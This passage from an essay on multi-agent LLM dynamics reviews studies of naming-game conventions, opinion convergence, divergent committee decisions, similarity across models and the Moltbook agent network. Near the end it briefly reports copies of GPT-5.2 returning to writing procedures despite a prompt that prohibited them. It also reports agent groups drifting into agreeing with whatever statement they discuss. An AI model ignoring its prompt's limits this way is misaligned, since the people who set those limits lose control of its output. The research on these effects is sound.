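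The same researchers ran at least five other mixed pairs, including Grok with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with Gemini 3 Flash. The compression check described earlier gave ratios of 3.2 to 3.8 for the mixed pairs and above 9 for nearly all the self-talk. The lower ratios may mean that mixed conversations are richer, as one reader concluded, but they could also come from shorter files, because longer files of this kind usually compress better. The list doesn't give the length of the files or the number of conversations in each.

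The feedback equation can lead two different models to a state that neither reaches with a copy of itself, if one trait in a message can prompt a different trait in the reply. Suppose the level of ceremony in model A's replies is 0.9 times the level of invention in its partner's last message, plus 0.1, and A's replies contain no invention. The level of invention in model B's replies is 0.9 times the level of ceremony in its partner's last message, and B's replies contain no ceremony. Two copies of A settle at a ceremony level of 0.1, and two copies of B settle at zero for both traits. When A talks to B, A's ceremony rises to 0.53 and B's invention to 0.47.

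These numbers are invented too, but the idea is easy to test. If the ritual arose because Sonnet was paired with Grok, new conversations between them should keep producing similar rituals, even if the colour and the covenant are different each time. If the first conversation was an accident, most new ones should not produce such rituals.

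## Groups of models and agents in public use

A group can have hundreds of members who read only some of the others' messages, and some members may be people. The three explanations of where self-talk settles lead to different predictions for such groups.

| Group | Corpus | Training | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies of one model | The group ends as similar group discussions do in the training text | The model's usual ending, until a new release changes it | Shared leanings grow, depending on who reads whom and how much history they keep |
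| Models from several developers | Similar endings, whichever developers' models take part | The ending depends on whose models take part | The least responsive models lead the others |
| Agents with tools and a task | The work ends as written accounts of such work do | Extra plans, checks and offers of help | New results prevent loops, which start when the results stop |
| A group that includes people | The exchange follows the conventions of online discussion | The models adapt to the people in trained ways | People bring new material and leave, so the group settles less |

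The corpus and training explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for models from several developers. Most experiments with groups give the agents a goal, such as matching a partner or reaching a decision, so they are better tests of how feedback works in a group than of what a group does without a goal.

### Agreeing on a name

In a naming game, two players each pick a word from a list without seeing the other's choice, and they score if the words match. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play it, choosing from ten letters instead of words. A program paired the copies at random. Both players gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each copy saw its last five games, but the prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

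The groups still came to use a single letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds, where a round is enough games to involve the whole group. Groups of 200 also agreed. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that models that reach agreement do so 2 to 28 times faster than the simple rule-following agents of the classical theory.

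The models' agreement is not very surprising. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that rewards for matching are known to produce conventions, so the experiment doesn't show which conventions models would form without such rewards. The letter the models settle on is more informative, because every letter earns the same reward.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when single copies had no detectable preference. When copies of Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M, they chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, 48.7 per cent in their second and 56.3 per cent in their third.

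The difference came from how the copies reacted to failure. A copy that played M and then Q, and failed to match its partner both times, went back to M 85 per cent of the time. After failing with Q and then M, a copy went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. M therefore began to match more often, and copies almost always repeated a letter that had just matched. Testing only first choices would not have revealed this preference for M, because it appeared only once the copies had some history to react to.

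Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the results can't be distinguished from models repeating what they learned in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that groups favoured certain conventions even when their members started out neutral. This is a reasonable answer for the choice of letter. A model may well have read that players in such games should match, but it seems less likely to have read that they should prefer M after two failures.

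Ashery and colleagues also disturbed groups that had settled, by adding agents that always played the other letter. With Llama 3, one such agent among 48 was enough to overturn the weaker letter, whereas in one case with Llama 2 the dissenters had to make up 67 per cent of the group. Groups of Llama 3.1 copies abandoned the weaker letter without any dissenters, so it wasn't a stable state for them. All three models are Meta releases, and their differences fit the training explanation, although their pretraining text also differed. Because the dissenters never stopped, the experiment measures how much pressure a convention can withstand, not whether a group returns to it after a brief disturbance.

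### Larger groups and longer memories

Small groups of models behave somewhat like Pólya's urn, where early chance events determine the outcome, but large ones don't. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible short history. They then used those probabilities to simulate groups of agents, which takes far less computation than running the models.

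When GPT-4o's simulated agents had to choose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that agreed on "African" rose from 63 per cent to 72, 98 and then 100 as the groups grew. Whichever word gets an early lead tends to win in a small group, but in a larger one the early chance differences mostly cancel out, so the slight bias in how the agents respond determines the result. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

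A group can settle on the word that its members initially disfavour. On their own, Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Four models made nearly the same first choices between "her" and "his", but groups based on Qwen and Microsoft's Phi settled on "her", while those based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". This counts against the corpus explanation's prediction of similar endings across developers.

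Who plays with whom also matters. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 naming games with 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, each able to play with only three neighbours. Some networks had short routes between all members, and others had tight local clusters. The table gives the average number of pairings before the number of letters in use stopped changing much.

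| Network | Agents remember 2 games | Agents remember 10 games |
|---|---|---|
| Short routes between members | 419 | 615 |
| Local clusters | 926 | 190 |

The feedback explanation correctly predicts that connections and memory matter, but a longer memory doesn't always make a group settle faster. It did in the clustered networks, because each cluster quickly settled on its own letter, leaving the whole group settled but not in agreement. In both kinds of network, longer memories left more letters in use.

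Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini 240 of the decisions Gemini had faced, with the same histories. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini 95 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o mini did so 94 per cent of the time. Models from three developers therefore respond to a short history in much the same way, at least in this game. Flint and colleagues' results show that such small differences can still lead large groups to opposite outcomes.

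### Agreeing with opposite claims

Groups that exchange arguments can also converge, sometimes on whichever statement the experimenter chose. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 copies of a model discuss the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced. At each step, one agent tried to persuade another, and the second agent could move one point towards the first agent's opinion on a seven-point scale.

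When opinions started evenly spread, the groups came to agree that the ship remains the same. Other groups, asked to discuss the statement that the ship becomes different, came to agree with that instead. This happened with both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and when all the agents started at one extreme or the other. The groups seem to have been drawn towards agreeing with whichever statement they discussed.

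The two models differed when everyone started by disagreeing, about 70 per cent of them strongly. Mistral groups still moved towards agreement, but Llama groups remained on the disagreeing side. Llama groups can therefore end in at least two states, depending on where they start. One likely reason is that Llama agents accepted almost any argument in the evenly spread groups, so they would tend to follow a large majority. Mistral agents readily accepted arguments for the statement and resisted arguments against it.

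The corpus explanation could account for why models from different developers share a tendency to agree, but post-training could equally account for it, since developers commonly use it to make models helpful and pleasant. The arguments also became repetitive. In the Mistral groups that started at the extremes, only 21 to 23 per cent of the persuaders' statements were unique.

### Committees that reach different decisions

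A group can settle in every run and still be unpredictable if small differences at the start determine where it settles. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) tested this with committees of five agents that discussed policy questions for 20 rounds. Each round, every agent wrote an argument and stated how strongly it favoured each of three options.

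The researchers first removed all randomness, so that committees of Qwen2.5-7B agents produced an identical discussion on every rerun. They then gave the committees 20 versions of each question that differed only in wording or layout. The committees' preferences diverged over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed. Wording usually had less effect when the agents judged independently, so the discussion was amplifying existing differences.

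They also ran committees through commercial services, where chance can't be fully removed. To measure how fast repeated runs separated, they fitted a growth rate λ to the average distance between the committees' preferences from round 3 to round 20. A rate of λ multiplies that distance by e^(17λ) over those 17 rounds. These are the results for a question about health care:

| Committee | λ | Growth of the distance |
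|---|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no assigned roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Several models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Mixing models made committees without roles much less predictable but made almost no difference to those with roles. The single-model committees used only GPT-4.1 mini, while the mixed ones included larger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. A positive λ also doesn't prove that the committees are chaotic in the mathematical sense. The distance between preferences among three options has a maximum, so it must stop growing at some point.

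Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, traced where such differences can begin. When a model's two most likely next tokens have nearly equal scores, a slight change inside the model can reverse their order. They made small and large changes to the model's activations at such points, and the text changed within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials. The same changes had no effect in any of 2,560 trials at points where one token scored far higher than the rest.

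Most changes of wording probably have little effect on the committee. The researchers followed 15 of the altered discussions to the end, and three reached a different decision. They had chosen discussions that had already changed, so this isn't an estimate of how often an ordinary slip alters a decision. They also didn't test whether a committee amplifies a changed token more than a single model does.

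### How similar are different developers' models?

The corpus explanation would gain support if models from different developers gave much the same answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had many models answer 100 such requests 50 times each, then compared the answers' embeddings. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, against 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise phone cases.

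Unrelated answers are a weak comparison, though, because any two descriptions of a phone case have a lot in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, which already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these did, so the effect is real, but smaller than it first appeared.

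In the best-known example, models had to write a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90 per cent of 2,150 answers from 43 models used a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may have learned a common human habit. Neither group of researchers has a reliable set of human answers for comparison, so neither can tell whether models are less varied than people.

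Under the feedback equation, models can give the same first reply and still end a long conversation far apart, so similar single answers don't imply similar endings. The corpus could therefore explain much of what models have in common at first, even if training determines how they differ 30 turns later.

### Moltbook

AI agents also interact outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network for them that Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026. It works much like the discussion site Reddit, except that people can watch but not post. According to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), it had 2.85 million agents by 3 March.

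People still have a good deal of influence over what the agents post. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), many of the agents are personal assistants or coding tools used for work elsewhere. Most run on software called OpenClaw, which gives each agent a file of principles such as "have opinions". These files can affect what an agent posts, so a post about consciousness may reflect the owner's settings as much as the model's tendencies.

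Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, analysed 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments written by 47,379 agents in the site's first weeks. The most active 1 per cent of these agents accounted for 76 per cent of the activity. An earlier study that the paper cites attributed 32 per cent of all comments to four accounts. A few owners could therefore have a large effect on the totals.

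Science and technology made up 28 per cent of the posts with an identifiable subject, economics and finance 23 per cent, and philosophy and opinion 10 per cent. Agents wrote about themselves in 21 per cent of posts, which is a large share, but Moltbook as a whole didn't turn into a discussion of consciousness.

Of the comments, 47.9 per cent had little substance, compared with 4.7 per cent of the posts. That category combines polite acknowledgements, predictable replies and automated advertising. Feedback could explain some of the acknowledgements and predictable replies, but there is little reason to use attractors to explain advertising on a social network.

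Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that the average content of a day's posts soon became almost constant, while individual posts remained very different. New phrases kept appearing and old ones dropping out. This resembles a Markov chain in which the share of time spent in each state settles in the long run, although the state keeps changing. But a constant average doesn't show that the agents influenced one another, since thousands of agents that each stuck to their own subjects would also produce one.

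Li and colleagues found that agents hardly adapted to the agents they talked to. This may be why Moltbook as a whole didn't settle into one kind of exchange. Its threads are also short, whereas drift in self-talk usually takes many turns. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may mostly imitate the surface of human forums, without sustained exchange.

A small simulation suggests how longer threads on Moltbook might develop. The researchers who recorded the "synchroil" conversation also built a copy of the forum from its main prompts and some of its posts, and let agents based on Claude keep talking. After turn 20, the agents were discussing consciousness and kept ending their messages with "one late-night conversation at a time".

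This fits the idea that a few similar agents need time together before they drift. But Moltbook already contained popular discussions of consciousness, so the agents could have picked up the topic from the posts in the simulation. A better test would give the agents only posts about finance and compare threads of different lengths.

Moltbook provides little evidence about teams of agents that work together for days on a shared task. Agents there may have tools and jobs, but posting is usually secondary to that work. The prediction that loops start when tools stop returning new results therefore still needs a direct test, such as cutting off a team's search results halfway through a job.

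### Stopping, or bringing in something new

Letting models end the conversation is the simplest remedy for farewell loops, and Anthropic's experiment with Claude Opus 4 suggests that it works, since copies that could leave usually did so before the silences. External stopping rules are easy to add but can miss a loop. A rule that ends the conversation after six identical messages would catch a repeated emoji, but it would miss Olmo's farewells, whose wording changed every time, and copies of GPT-5.2 that keep producing new versions of a plan. A rule based on similar meaning could catch these cases, but it might also stop a team that is making slow progress. Neither rule would undo drift that happened before the conversation ended.

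Outside information should weaken feedback by interrupting the exchange of similar messages. Suppose each reply keeps 95 per cent of a trait from the previous message and adds 0.1, so that the trait would eventually reach 2.0. If every fifth message comes from an outsider and shows none of the trait, the four replies in between reach 0.10, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.37 before the next outside message resets it to zero, so the trait stays below a fifth of the level it would otherwise reach.

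That calculation assumes that a reply depends only on the latest message. A model given the whole transcript may return to its old subject more quickly. This is roughly what happened in the simulation described earlier, where occasional unrelated passages had only a brief effect. More frequent interruptions, or information that the agents have to use, might work better. A person in the group could provide both, but the group experiments described here used only models.

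### Mixing models and trimming history

Mixing different models does not reliably stop them from settling into the same states. Four models taking turns to paraphrase a text still fell into a two-step cycle, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that models from different developers often start with similar ideas. One model in a mixed pair may also make the other behave more like itself, as Ko and Geiping found with Claude Haiku.

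Mixing models could still widen the range of possible endings. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) fits an equation in which each agent is repeatedly pulled back toward an underlying belief, and finds that groups settle within the range of those beliefs. Adding a model with a very different belief would extend that range. But a wider range may also make the result harder to predict. On the health-care question, the mixed committees without roles were the least predictable that Shimao and colleagues tested.

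More direct evidence supports shortening the history. When Shimao and colleagues showed committee members only the last three arguments instead of the last 15, repeated runs diverged more slowly on all four questions tested. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's naming games, agents with shorter memories ended up using fewer different letters. SmolLM, a tiny model, also stopped repeating itself more easily when it could see less of its own text.

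These results describe different benefits. A group that no longer sees its early messages is less affected by accidents at the start, but its own tendencies may have more influence, as in the chains of learners that end at their prior. Trimming the history could therefore make a committee's decisions more consistent and its discussions more alike. That may suit someone who wants a dependable recommendation, but probably not someone who wants new ideas. Trimming can also remove facts that a team needs for its task, and none of these experiments measured that loss.

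Changing the prompt is another easy option, though Schaeffer and colleagues tested it only on single answers. Asking models to write a metaphor as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one measure of variety across all their answers combined. But the number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance, so much of the added variety may have been in the wording. Even that variety could fade in a long conversation. Copies of GPT-5.2, for example, returned to making procedures despite a prompt that prohibited them.
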